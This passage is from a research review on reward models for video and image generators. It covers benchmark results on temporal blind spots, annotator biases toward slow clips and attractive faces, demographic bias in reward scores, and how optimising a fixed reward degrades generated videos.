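Scores that bunch together make the problem worse. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to rate 240 videos from 1 to 5 and compared the results with human ratings. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote its rating as a number, the ratings fell in a narrow high band with a standard deviation of 0.20. Reading the rating from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 raised this to 0.26, and adding a list of explicit criteria raised it to 0.47. Tang and colleagues warn that bunched scores leave reinforcement learning with almost no gradient, but GRPO with its usual rescaling would more likely amplify noise. By contrast,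 Gemini-3.1-Pro spread its ratings too widely, and the criteria brought its spread closer to that of the human ratings.

### Changing one property at a time

Li, He and colleagues tried to remove the competing differences. They took a generated clip, the anchor, and made it worse in one respect while keeping the others the same. The anchor is then the better video by construction, so nobody has to label the pair. IsoVRBench contains 8,000 such pairs, 1,000 for each of eight interventions.

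Two of the interventions reuse the anchor's own frames:

- Temporal Shuffle cuts the clip into six segments and reorders them so that none stays in place. Reordering is hard to see in a still scene, so the researchers used the 1,000 anchors with the most motion.
- Frame Hold keeps 8 to 12 frames and repeats each until the next, which turns smooth motion into jumps.

Three others use the anchor's generator to make new material:

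- Motion Re-gen keeps 8 or 12 frames in place and generates new motion between them.
- Attribute Edit changes or removes one attribute in the prompt, generates a new clip from the same random seed, and has the reward model score that clip against the original prompt.
- Reduced Steps generates the clip again with 8 denoising steps instead of 50.

The remaining three substitute a weaker generator:

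- Weak Gen (5B) and Weakest Gen (1.3B) give the same prompt to models with about 5 billion and 1.3 billion parameters.
- Aligned Weak Gen gives the 5-billion-parameter model the anchor's first frame as well as the prompt.

A weaker generator changes several properties at once, so these last pairs resemble those in ordinary preference benchmarks. For reward models with separate outputs, Li, He and colleagues used the output that matches the altered property. This way, a video could not win a comparison of motion quality because of its brighter lighting, as one did in the kitchen example.

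The researchers also checked that people could see the changes. For each intervention, raters judged 45 altered pairs and eight control pairs of identical clips, with the option of calling a pair equal. They agreed with the intended answer on 347 of the 360 altered pairs (96.4%) and called all 64 control pairs equal.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each of nine reward models, two general vision-language models and the human raters preferred the anchor. A tie counts as wrong.

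| Model | Temporal Shuffle | Frame Hold | Motion Re-gen | Attribute Edit | Reduced Steps | Weak Gen (5B) | Weakest Gen (1.3B) | Aligned Weak Gen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8 | 71.6 | 84.7 | 74.1 | 78.5 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| PickScore | 45.0 | 54.2 | 68.3 | 78.0 | 68.0 | 89.6 | 79.4 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 47.7 | 49.5 | 54.3 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
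| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 52.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 71.7 | 76.8 | 86.7 | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| VideoScore v1 | 49.5 | 39.8 | 75.2 | 49.6 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 78.8 | 74.4 | 66.2 |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 54.2 | 34.9 | 64.7 | 60.1 | 70.2 | 82.4 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 64.5 |
| VisionReward | 27.7 | 31.7 | 45.0 | 66.2 | 80.0 | 86.3 | 72.6 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| VideoScore2 | 38.2 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 62.1 | 47.6 | 61.0 | 49.4 | 47.0 | 47.9 |
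| LiFT | 11.9 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 24.8 | 21.9 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (general) | 58.9 | 64.7 | 57.5 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 57.1 | 60.8 | 64.8 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 82.6 | 72.8 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| People | 100 | 93 | 100 | 98 | 84 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 96.4 |

VideoReward has the highest average, 73.3%, but picks the correctly ordered clip in only 60.8% of the shuffled pairs, where people were right every time. Six of the nine reward models score below 50% on shuffled clips. On held frames, VideoReward reaches 71.6%, compared with 93% for people. The human samples are small, but 45 correct answers out of 45 would be very unlikely if the true rate were much below 92%, so sampling error cannot explain the gap on shuffled clips.

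The reward models did much better on picture quality. VideoScore v1 scored the anchor higher than the clip with fewer denoising steps in 80.5% of pairs, compared with 84% for human raters, a difference that could be due to chance. These results support the narrower claim that the models detect a poor picture about as well as people do but often miss what happens over time, as VisionReward did with the human movement in *RealDPO*.

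GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, which were not trained as reward models, show the same weakness, at 58.9% and 57.1% on shuffled clips. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and both models received only eight frames per clip.

PickScore complicates the argument from *OnlineVPO*. It scores each frame separately, yet it has the second-highest average among the reward models and beats every version of VideoScore at telling the anchor from Weak Gen (5B). An image reward can evidently rank videos well when one generator makes better pictures. PickScore fails when the videos differ in motion, with 45.0% on shuffled clips and 54.2% on held frames.

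Accuracy on existing benchmarks does not reveal this problem. Li, He and colleagues compared the nine reward models' rankings on shuffled clips with their rankings on five published benchmarks, two of which test whether models understand time in video. The rank correlations ranged from −0.15 to +0.37. None was distinguishable from zero, although with nine models only a strong correlation would have been. Benchmark accuracy may be uninformative here partly because a model can do well on preference benchmarks by recognising which generator made each clip.

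### What a tie means

How ties are counted greatly affects some of these figures. LiFT scores 19.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it gives both videos the same score in 61% of pairs and these ties count as errors. It produces only ten distinct scores, and 40% of clips receive 0.9. If ties are left out, its accuracy is 50.7%, close to random. Hong and colleagues' rule for broken objects, which gives half a point for a tie, would also give it about 50%.

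Li, He and colleagues count ties as wrong because people can see a difference that the score does not reflect. The rule is reasonable for measuring perception, but it treats weak and misleading feedback as equally bad. In training, a wrong ranking is worse than a tie because it makes a fault more common, whereas a tie only fails to correct it.

VisionReward's accuracy on shuffled clips is 27.7%, the second-lowest in the table, largely because it ties two videos whenever they get the same answers to its fixed questions. Excluding ties raises its accuracy on shuffled clips to 47.4% and its overall average from 58.0% to 71.3%, second only to VideoReward's 73.6%. VideoScore v1.1 has a more serious problem with held frames. It rarely ties, and among untied pairs it prefers the stuttering clip about 60% of the time. Training on that preference could push a generator towards stutter.

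### More frames help with stutter but not with order

If sparse sampling caused these failures, more frames should fix them. Li, He and colleagues scored the same 2,000 shuffled and held pairs with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 48 frames per clip, up to each model's limit. Going from four frames to that limit raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points on held frames and 1.5 points on shuffled clips.

Three models gained much more than that on held frames. VideoReward improved by 24.6 points, to 82.3%, GPT-4.1 by 18.9 and Qwen3-VL-8B by 16.2. This makes sense, because a clip built from 8 to 12 repeated frames can look like an ordinary sequence until a model samples more than ten frames. On shuffled clips, VideoReward rose from about chance to 66.1%, the best result of any model at any frame count, but GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B each lost more than six points. VideoScore samples 48 frames by default and is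 still close to chance on shuffled clips.

Each shuffled segment lasts about 0.85 seconds, so even eight evenly spaced frames include at least one from every segment. The sampled frames therefore contain evidence of the wrong order, but the model has to relate frames that are far apart in time to detect it. Training can teach a model to do this. Li, He and colleagues trained two reward models with VideoReward's architecture on 160,000 pairs made by the same interventions, still at two frames per second. Accuracy on shuffled clips rose to 84.9% for the model that started from the plain vision-language network and 89.5% for the one that started from VideoReward. The test used new prompts but the same interventions, so the models may have learned to detect these particular alterations.

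Even so, the result counts against the strongest version of the perception view. The reward model could learn order despite its small network and sparse frames, but its training on human preferences had not taught it to use order reliably. Part of the problem was therefore the training data rather than the model's design.

### Are shuffled clips a fair test?

Video generators do not normally put whole segments in the wrong order, so a reward model could fail to detect shuffled segments and still detect the mistakes generators do make. A shuffled clip also contains abrupt cuts, which are common in edited film and which annotators may never have had reason to mark down.

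Motion Re-gen answers the objection better, because the anchor's own generator produces the faulty motion. People identified the anchor in all 45 pairs. VideoReward, the best reward model, did so in 84.7%, but most of the others were far less accurate than people, and the median model scored 56.8%, or 67.2% when ties are excluded.

To check that only the motion had changed, Li, He and colleagues showed raters single frames from 45 of these pairs, taken where the two clips differed most. The raters judged 41 pairs of frames equal in quality, and the other four split three to one. PickScore scores frames separately and so cannot judge motion, yet it preferred the anchor in 68.3% of the full set, which suggests that the frames still differed in some way it can detect. VideoReward's 84.7% may depend partly on the same difference, so these models could be worse at judging motion than the table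 suggests.

Attribute Edit and Reduced Steps also resemble ordinary errors, since generators often miss a detail of the prompt or produce a rough picture. The best reward model detected the altered attribute in 78.9% of pairs, against 98% for people, so reward models also miss errors that don't involve time. Most reward models judged picture quality less accurately when the fault was milder. When the worse clip had 16 denoising steps instead of 8, accuracy on untied pairs fell by 7 to 14 points for eight of the nine models, and the best model reached only 69.2%. A good generator's faults are probably closer to these milder ones.

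A reward model's accuracy also depends on the kind of video. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling*, VideoReward's motion-quality score agreed with viewers on only 23% of tampered clips. It reached 71.6% on held frames in IsoVRBench, but those clips came from a single, more capable generator, and the result may not hold elsewhere.

IsoVRBench does not vary how complicated the scenes are, either. For example, it does not compare a scene of one person walking with a scene of five people passing things to each other. It gives good evidence that reward models miss temporal faults and faults in detail, but only indirect evidence that they do worse in more complicated scenes.

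### Judging whether events make sense

Some failures can't be caught just by looking for visible defects, since a falling apple can look smooth and still fall the wrong way. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, gave video generators a starting image and an instruction, such as a person quickly pulling away a tablecloth, and tested whether the generated events made sense. To test automatic judges, they also built WorldRewardBench, which has about 6,000 preference pairs from 1,400 of the videos. Fifteen trained annotators rated the videos from 1 to 5 for reasoning quality (40% of the total score), temporal consistency (30%) and visual appeal (30%). In each pair, the video with the higher total won, unless the totals differed by less than 0.1, which counted as a tie.

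When the judges saw both videos together, Qwen3.5-9B agreed with the annotators on 74.4% of untied pairs, Qwen3.5-27B on 73.1%, GPT-5.4 on 71.4% and Gemini-3.1-Flash on 63.0%. Reward models normally score one video at a time, which is harder, and Qwen3.5-27B's agreement fell to 67.6% when it did this. All the judges did worst on videos that had to preserve or update information such as text and numbers, with agreement between 58% and 66% even when they saw both videos. These are general vision-language models, so the figures apply to VideoReward and similar models only by analogy. The totals also include visual appeal, so a judge could agree with the annotators without noticing the failure of reasoning.

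The judge's accuracy fell steeply on close comparisons. It was right in 89.1% of pairs where the annotators' totals differed by more than 1.5 points, but in only 47.5% of pairs where they differed by 0.5 or less. The annotators' own verdicts are presumably less certain on close pairs, so some of this decline is noise in the labels. The decline is still a concern for GRPO, which compares several videos from the same generator and the same prompt. Most of those will be closer in quality than videos from two different systems, so training would depend heavily on the comparisons where judges are least accurate.

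Wu and colleagues attribute some of the errors to sparse frames. The annotators ranked Seedance 2.0 first among the generators, while the judge, which received eight frames per video, ranked it third behind two versions of Sora 2. They say the judge missed smoother and more physically faithful motion in Seedance's clips. Their own comparison gives this explanation limited support, since raising Qwen3.5-27B from about ten frames to four per second changed its agreement on untied pairs from 73.1% to 72.3%. As with the shuffled clips, adding frames did not help much by itself.

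Specific questions worked better than direct comparisons. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B answer five to seven questions about each video, such as the order of events or the cause of a change, and compared its answers with known correct ones. The resulting ranking of generators had a correlation of 0.955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.804 for the ranking from direct comparisons. The questions came with denser sampling and prepared answers, which may also have contributed to the advantage. Still, the result suggests that a judge can sometimes detect a fault when asked about it specifically but miss it when asked for a general verdict.

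### From a blind spot to a worse generator

A static test cannot show whether a reward model's blind spot will harm the generator. A reward model that ignores frame order will not train a generator to shuffle its clips, because shuffled clips score no higher and the generator rarely produces them. A blind spot alone leaves a fault about as common as it was before training, which may be why training on a single reward changed the number of broken objects in Janus-Pro so little. The fault should become more common only if it tends to occur with something that raises the score, like the bright lighting in the kitchen.

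A reward model's inability to see errors also does not explain well when a run goes wrong. When *Diffusion-DRF* tuned a generator on VideoReward, the VBench-2.0 score improved at first and then gradually declined. The reward model stayed the same throughout, so its accuracy on a fixed set of clips cannot explain why the score started to fall. With PickScore, the score fell below that of the untuned generator early on. The two reward models' averages on IsoVRBench differ by less than four points, which does little to explain such different runs, although PickScore's much weaker results on motion fit the difference better.

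To show that poor perception caused a decline, researchers have to improve the reward model's perception and then repeat the generator's training. Li, He and colleagues came close to this with the two reward models trained on altered clips, and viewers preferred the resulting generators by a modest margin to one tuned on VideoReward.

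## The view that the human preference data teach the wrong thing

VideoReward's architecture learned to use the order of frames when Li, He and colleagues trained it on suitable pairs, so VideoReward's weakness came partly from its training data. Some researchers go further and argue that a reward model that perceived videos more accurately would not be enough, because the human labels themselves teach the wrong thing. An annotator choosing between two videos weighs how well each follows the prompt against how pleasant it is to watch, but records only the choice. Even a reward model that predicted every choice correctly would pass both influences on to the generator.

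On this view, some of the reward model's errors come from the annotators. A held-out reward model trained on similar choices would share those errors, and the people who judge the final videos might too.

### Why annotators choose slow clips

Current generators make clean slow clips much more reliably than clean fast ones. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators often choose the slow, clean clip over a livelier one with visible errors. For example, they might prefer a clip of a dancer who barely moves to one in which she performs the whole routine but her arm briefly bends the wrong way. Each choice is reasonable, but a generator trained on thousands of them learns to make clips with little motion. The paper compares this to the way annotators of language models favour longer answers.

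Their first experiment used ordinary DPO. They generated two five-second clips from independent noise for each of 30,000 prompts and asked annotators to consider text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency. Removing ties left about 10,000 pairs. The criteria did not include the amount of movement, and a nearly still clip can easily do well on visual quality and temporal consistency.

Training on these pairs improved the generator's picture quality and made its videos match the prompt better, but the videos had less motion. On MotionBench, a set of 419 prompts about people in action, dynamic degree fell from 83.7 to 72.6. Neither the labelling nor the training used a reward model, so a reward model's poor perception cannot explain the drop.

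### Giving both clips the same motion

To stop motion from deciding the comparison, Wu and colleagues build both clips from one real video. They take its latent x, mix it with two different samples of noise, and let the generator finish each mixture:

x_A = (1 − η) · x + η · ε_A

x_B = (1 − η) · x + η · ε_B

The value of η, between 0.65 and 0.8, sets how much of the real video the noise replaces. With 40 denoising steps and η at 0.75, the generator would skip the first 10 steps and run the remaining 30. Early steps determine the large movements, so both clips take these from the real video and differ mainly in details such as hands and faces. Both clips need the same η. When the researchers used different values, the loss fell quickly but the videos did not improve, probably because the generator learned to recognise traces of η instead of quality.

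With one label per clip, this design preserved more of the movement but improved quality less. The two clips are so alike that they offer less variety to learn from. They also share patches of real footage, which DPO can push the generator away from along with the rest of the losing clip.

DenseDPO therefore asks for a label on each second of video. Because the clips follow the same motion, annotators can compare the first second of A with the first second of B, and so on. In more than 60% of the labelled pairs, each clip won at least one segment. A single verdict on such a pair either becomes a tie or rewards the faults in the winning clip along with its good parts. The new loss adds up the segments:

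L = −log sigmoid( −β · Σ_f l_f · (Δ_A,f − Δ_B,f) )

Here l_f is +1 if A wins segment f and −1 if B wins it. Δ is the ordinary DPO term, computed within a single segment. Tied segments drop out.

Wu and colleagues labelled 10,000 pairs this way, a third as many as in the other runs. The labelling took annotators about as long as giving 30,000 verdicts on whole clips, so the method needs fewer videos but about the same amount of labour. More than 80% of the pairs contained at least one usable segment, whereas only about a third of the pairs in the other runs were usable. The table shows the results on MotionBench.

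| Training pairs | Dynamic degree (VBench) | Movement (VisionReward) | Imaging quality (VBench) | Visual quality (VisionReward) | Text alignment (VisionReward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 83.69 | 0.840 | 56.26 | 0.112 | 0.261 |
| Independent clips, one label | 72.55 | 0.709 | 61.20 | 0.172 | 0.355 |
| Shared motion, one label | 79.95 | 0.839 | 59.84 | 0.152 | 0.347 |
| Shared motion, label per second | 84.73 | 0.858 | 61.52 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

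DenseDPO kept the movement and matched or slightly beat ordinary DPO on quality. The effect was smaller on VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 prompts with difficult motion, where ordinary DPO lowered dynamic degree from 84.2 to 80.3 and DenseDPO raised it to 85.4. Human viewers rated DenseDPO's clips from this set as more dynamic than ordinary DPO's and about equal in other respects.

These results fit a slow-motion bias, but they do not measure how much of the lost motion came from annotators preferring slower clips. The new design changes the training videos as well as the comparison. Clips that start from real footage of sport or dance probably contain more good motion than clips made from pure noise, so the generator's videos may have kept their motion partly because of the training clips. Counting how often annotators chose the slower clip would be a more direct test.

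Automatic judges also did better when they judged one second at a time. VideoReward agreed with annotators on 71.9% of untied one-second segments but on 59.7% of whole clips. For OpenAI's o3, a general model, agreement was 70.0% on segments and 53.5% on whole clips, but it reached 70.6% on whole clips when o3 judged each second separately and the majority decided. Training on o3's segment labels gave nearly the same quality and movement as training on human ones, although it used 5.5 times as many videos. Judges may therefore seem to perceive video poorly partly because they are asked for one verdict on a clip whose quality varies.

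### What people like in a face

With still images of faces, researchers can test annotators' taste more directly. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four supposedly AI-generated faces, though two in each set were photographs. Some ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, they all rated how attractive each face was.

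The researchers compared only the two photographs in each set, which should be about equal in fidelity. Under both instructions, participants tended to rank higher the face they found more attractive (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics). The effect was weaker when the instruction mentioned fidelity (p = 0.028 for the difference). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

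Mannering and colleagues then tested reward models for the same preference. They edited 100 face images, changing the strength of one of 40 attributes at a time, and scored the resulting 16,000 images with the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five preference models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward, attractiveness ranked fourth, at 0.30, and the correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each image.

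The study's two controls are CLIP and the LAION aesthetics predictor, which the researchers describe as not trained on human preference data. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for either. CLIP is the more convincing control because PickScore and HPSv2.1 are fine-tuned versions of it, so the difference suggests that the link to attractiveness came from the preference labels. The LAION predictor is a weaker control because it learned from human ratings, though of single images rather than comparisons.

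Editing one attribute can accidentally change others, so the researchers also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3. In two collections, its scores correlated moderately (0.35) with human labels of attractiveness, which accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores.

Optimisation can make this taste override the prompt. ReNO adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise a score, leaving the generator itself unchanged. Mannering and colleagues used it with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With the generator PixArt-α, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even though the new images contradicted the prompt.

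The same taste could distort public leaderboards, which compute Elo ratings from visitors' choices between two images. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a leaderboard using their participants' choices. When the generated faces were more attractive than the photographs, they led by about 124 points, equivalent to winning roughly two comparisons in three. When the photographs were more attractive, the photographs led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller, about 10 points on the 100-point scale instead of 34. The simulation shows that a leaderboard could reward a developer for prettier faces, but not whether any real leaderboard has done so.

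ImageReward may have done better because its annotators were instructed to judge images on their match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, while the people who labelled PickScore's training data clicked the image they personally preferred. The user study supports this explanation, but evidence from a single reward model is not enough to confirm it.

### Race and gender in the scores

ImageReward showed other biases despite its careful instructions. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender. For each demographic group, the researchers searched for starting noise that made the generator draw a person from that group, and then applied ReNO. With HPS as the reward, 89% of the images that began with a non-White person ended with one whom their classifier labelled White. The figure was 76% with ImageReward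 and 36% with CLIP.

Some of this shift may come from the generator reverting to its usual outputs, because the search had led it to unusual starting points. But when the rewards were minimised instead, people mostly kept their original classification, so the direction of the reward clearly mattered. Direct scoring also suggests that the rewards contributed to the shift. On matched images that differed mainly in race and gender, HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for a description such as "dishonest".

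When prompts stated the person's race and gender, optimising on PickScore instead raised the share of images flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

The CLIP results limit how much of this we can blame on preference labels. CLIP learned from images and their captions, not from human choices between images, yet optimising on it turned a third of the non-White people White and 26% of the women into men. Reward models that start from CLIP may inherit such associations before any training on preference labels. The exact figures need some caution, because Abdel Magid and colleagues also used CLIP's image features to classify race and gender.

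### From preference labels to tuned videos

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced gender preferences from human labels to finished videos. They first examined, activity by activity, whether annotators preferred images of men or women. In HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2.0, annotators favoured men in 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, they favoured women in 11 of 18, not far from an even split.

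Next, the researchers scored generated images of men and women doing the same things, with prompts that mentioned only a "person". Finally, they tuned a video generator, a faster version of VideoCrafter-2, on each reward. Before tuning, about 90% of the people in its videos were men. The table gives the score gap in standard deviations and the paper's gender measure converted to percentages.

| Reward model | Score gap, men minus women | Men in videos after tuning |
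|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

HPSv2.0 is the clearest example of bias passing from preference labels to a reward model and then to a generator. The labels it was trained on favoured men, it scored men higher than women, and the generator tuned with it showed even more men. CLIP, the starting point for all three reward models, had a gap of −0.07 between its scores for men and women, so preference training had changed HPSv2.0's gap substantially.

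The other two rewards are harder to interpret. Their gaps are close to CLIP's, yet tuning on them reduced the male majority by 20 to 30 percentage points. Training may have magnified a small difference in scores, or the generator may have changed for reasons only loosely related to gender. The labels behind HPSv2.1 are also unpublished, so outsiders cannot trace its scores to annotators' choices.

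For ethnicity, the reward model's scores did not match the annotators' preferences. White people received the largest share of those preferences in both datasets, 43% and 40%, but HPSv2.0 scored images of White people slightly below those of other groups on average. Abdel Magid and colleagues found the reverse for HPS. The two studies used different images and prompts, and their disagreement suggests that a bias measured in one setting may not appear in another.

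### Random noise and systematic bias

Labels can be wrong in two ways, but only random errors become harmless with more data. They mainly weaken the feedback. If careful viewers would prefer video A to video B 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If one label in five then flips at random, A wins only 74% of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 1.05. A is still ahead, and more labels make that ranking more certain.

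Now suppose that A is the better video by the developer's standard, but annotators choose B 60% of the time because it is slower and cleaner. The reward model learns a score gap of about 0.4 in B's favour. A million more labels of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise, and the order would still be wrong. The reward model's feedback is misleading, but its accuracy on held-out labels would not reveal this, because those labels contain the same bias.

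Wu and colleagues ran a useful test of the random kind. They flipped some of DenseDPO's labels and measured the tuned generator on VideoJAM-bench.

| Labels | Dynamic degree (VBench) | Visual quality (VisionReward) | Text alignment (VisionReward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, unaltered | 85.38 | 0.376 | 0.863 |
| 20% flipped | 84.85 | 0.368 | 0.846 |
| 40% flipped | 84.27 | 0.250 | 0.782 |
| Half as many | 84.25 | 0.305 | 0.806 |
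| Twice as many | 85.55 | 0.395 | 0.882 |

Flipping 40% of the labels removed most of the gain in visual quality but hardly affected movement. Ordinary DPO on unaltered human labels produced good-quality videos but lowered dynamic degree by four points. Random label errors therefore don't seem to have caused the loss of movement. Training on half the labels worked better than training on the full set with 40% flipped, so the researchers suggest that the quality of labels may matter more than their number. But the full set with 20% flipped worked better than half the labels, so moderate noise did less harm than losing half the data.

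Cai and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the labels were consistently skewed. They made two training sets of 2.94 million pairs, each pair showing a man and a woman doing the same thing. The man always won in one set, and the woman always won in the other. The reward models learned these biases, with score gaps of +1.53 and −0.74, respectively. After tuning, men made up about 98% of the people in videos under the first reward and 65% under the second.

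### Judging one video at a time

Some noise in preference data comes from asking annotators to compare two videos. When the videos are about equally good, or have different faults, the choice is close to a guess. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, instead have annotators judge one video at a time, with separate pass-or-fail verdicts for physical plausibility, deformed subjects and the match with the prompt. In a test with five annotators, raw agreement was 77% for single-video verdicts and 55% for comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.49 and 0.35 respectively.

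Bradley-Terry training requires pairs, so the researchers match videos that passed with videos that failed, even when their prompts differ. For physics and deformity, reward models trained on pairs across prompts were as accurate as those trained on pairs within prompts (79.5% and 79.2% on videos from other generators). Pairing across prompts also lets a prompt with only one video contribute to training.

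Pairing across prompts could introduce its own bias. If calm scenes pass more often than acrobatics, they will win most of the pairs that mix the two. Lian and colleagues balanced their prompts by subject, motion, style and camera control, but that does not make the pass rates equal.

Their second change concerns the scores of good videos. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training pushes passes above failures but does not limit the differences among the passes. A shortcut feature can therefore earn one acceptable video a much higher score than another, and GRPO will chase it. To prevent this, the researchers add pairs in which both videos passed, with the loss

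L = −½ · log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − ½ · log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2, so the good videos end up with similar scores. Lian and colleagues do not pair failures this way, because two deformed bodies may be deformed to very different degrees. They advise using ties only where a pass means equal quality.

HunyuanVideo, a 14-billion-parameter generator, was then tuned with a version of GRPO. The human fidelity score comes from VBench-2.0 and is the average of the scores for anatomy, clothing and identity.

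| Reward used in training | Human fidelity | VideoReward motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| VideoReward motion quality | 0.870 | 0.161 |
| SoliReward without ties | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| SoliReward with all ties | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| SoliReward with ties among passes only | 0.900 | 0.330 |

Adding ties among passes raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but the generator improved much more. It even scored higher on VideoReward's motion quality than the generator trained on that score. Still, the run without ties also improved on the untuned model, so it shows a smaller gain rather than reward hacking.

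Most of the gain in human fidelity came from identity, which rose from 0.786 to 0.860, while anatomy stayed at about 0.92. A person who moves less is easier to keep consistent, and neither measure in the table captures how much the videos move. A nearly still clip would also pass the tests for deformity and physics. SoliReward makes annotators agree more often, but it would not correct a preference for slow clips if its pass criteria also favor them.

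### When a preference counts as an error

Defenders of preference data can reply that some of these preferences are real. Many viewers would rather watch a calm clip than one with a melting arm, and many people who ask for a portrait would like an attractive face. A reward model that reproduces such choices is doing what its developers trained it to do. A critic who calls the choices errors needs some other standard to judge them by.

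The prompt is the least controversial standard for judging an output. Someone who asks for a dance and gets an almost motionless dancer has not received what they asked for, even if the picture is clean. HPSv2.1 failed the same standard when it favoured attractive faces for a prompt that asked for an unattractive one.

Mannering and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which attractiveness should affect the score only when the prompt mentions it. By that rule, a reward model should not score a handsome face higher for "a photo of a face", even though such an image satisfies the request. They built a correction based on this rule that adjusts the score according to the face's predicted attractiveness. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation between score and predicted attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. A developer who thinks users want attractive faces would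 have no reason to apply the correction.

Gender is harder still, because the prompt often leaves it open. Cai and colleagues measure bias as a departure from equal numbers of men and women, but they call this a diagnostic benchmark and accept that real proportions vary between activities. They chose not to train a neutral reward model because their generator already showed men about 90% of the time and they expected a neutral one to preserve that imbalance. The reward model that always favoured women brought the videos closer to parity, which is an improvement if equal representation is the standard. But its labels are indefensible as judgements of individual images, because the image of a woman wins whatever its quality.

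## The view that any fixed reward fails once it is optimised

Some researchers think that any fixed reward model will mislead a generator that trains against it for long enough. Each update moves the generator's output towards whatever scores well, and after enough updates the reward model is scoring videos unlike anything it learned from. Better labels and sharper perception would make the reward model more accurate on existing videos, but on this view they can't be enough, because the problem comes from the training loop.

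### Why a good test score offers little protection

A reward model's test accuracy describes its behaviour on a fixed set of outputs. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, strong optimisation pushes a generator towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Suppose again that every score is the sum of an output's real quality and an error. Nobody picked the test videos for their high scores, so errors that raise the score are not especially common among them. But a generator in training learns to produce the highest-scoring outputs, which tend to combine good quality with an error that raises the score.

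Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, offer a proof that some failure is unavoidable. The expected reward for a prompt is the average score of all possible images, weighted by their probabilities. This average can't exceed the highest score, so without any restraint the ideal generator would draw only the top-scoring image for each prompt. Stable Diffusion XL came close to this after tuning on PickScore, when its six images of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn lacked the variety of pose and background in the untuned model's images.

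A penalty for moving away from the original model weakens this effect, by an amount that depends on the penalty's weight, β. If two images are equally likely under the original model and score 0.80 and 0.70, the exact solution of the penalised objective makes the first 2.7 times as probable as the second when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as probable when β is 0.01.

Jena and colleagues prove that optimising a fixed reward leads to a loss of variety, a result they call the inevitability of reward hacking. The proof doesn't show that the top-scoring output is bad, because that depends on the reward model. The same proof would apply to a perfect reward model, whose single top-scoring image would be excellent.

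### A frozen reward, step by step

*CoRe* examines this process in video most closely, using Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open generator. Its reward model is a small added network, or head, that turns the features the generator computes from a noisy latent into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the head on pairs from VideoDPO, a preference dataset, then froze it and trained the generator to score higher.

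When the reward was the only term in the loss, it reached about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, developed grid-like artifacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. In another run, which added the ordinary flow-matching loss on real videos as an anchor, the videos deteriorated much more slowly.

| Measure | Step 0 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
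| Reward | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Dynamic degree | 68.1 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
| Imaging quality | 67.9 | 67.1 | 64.2 |
| Subject consistency | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| Score of real latents | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Score of generated latents | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Spread | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Dynamic degree is the share of test videos that VBench counts as moving. On a test set of 72 videos, these figures mean that the number of moving videos fell from 49 to 20. Subject consistency rose over the same period, as one would expect when fewer videos move.

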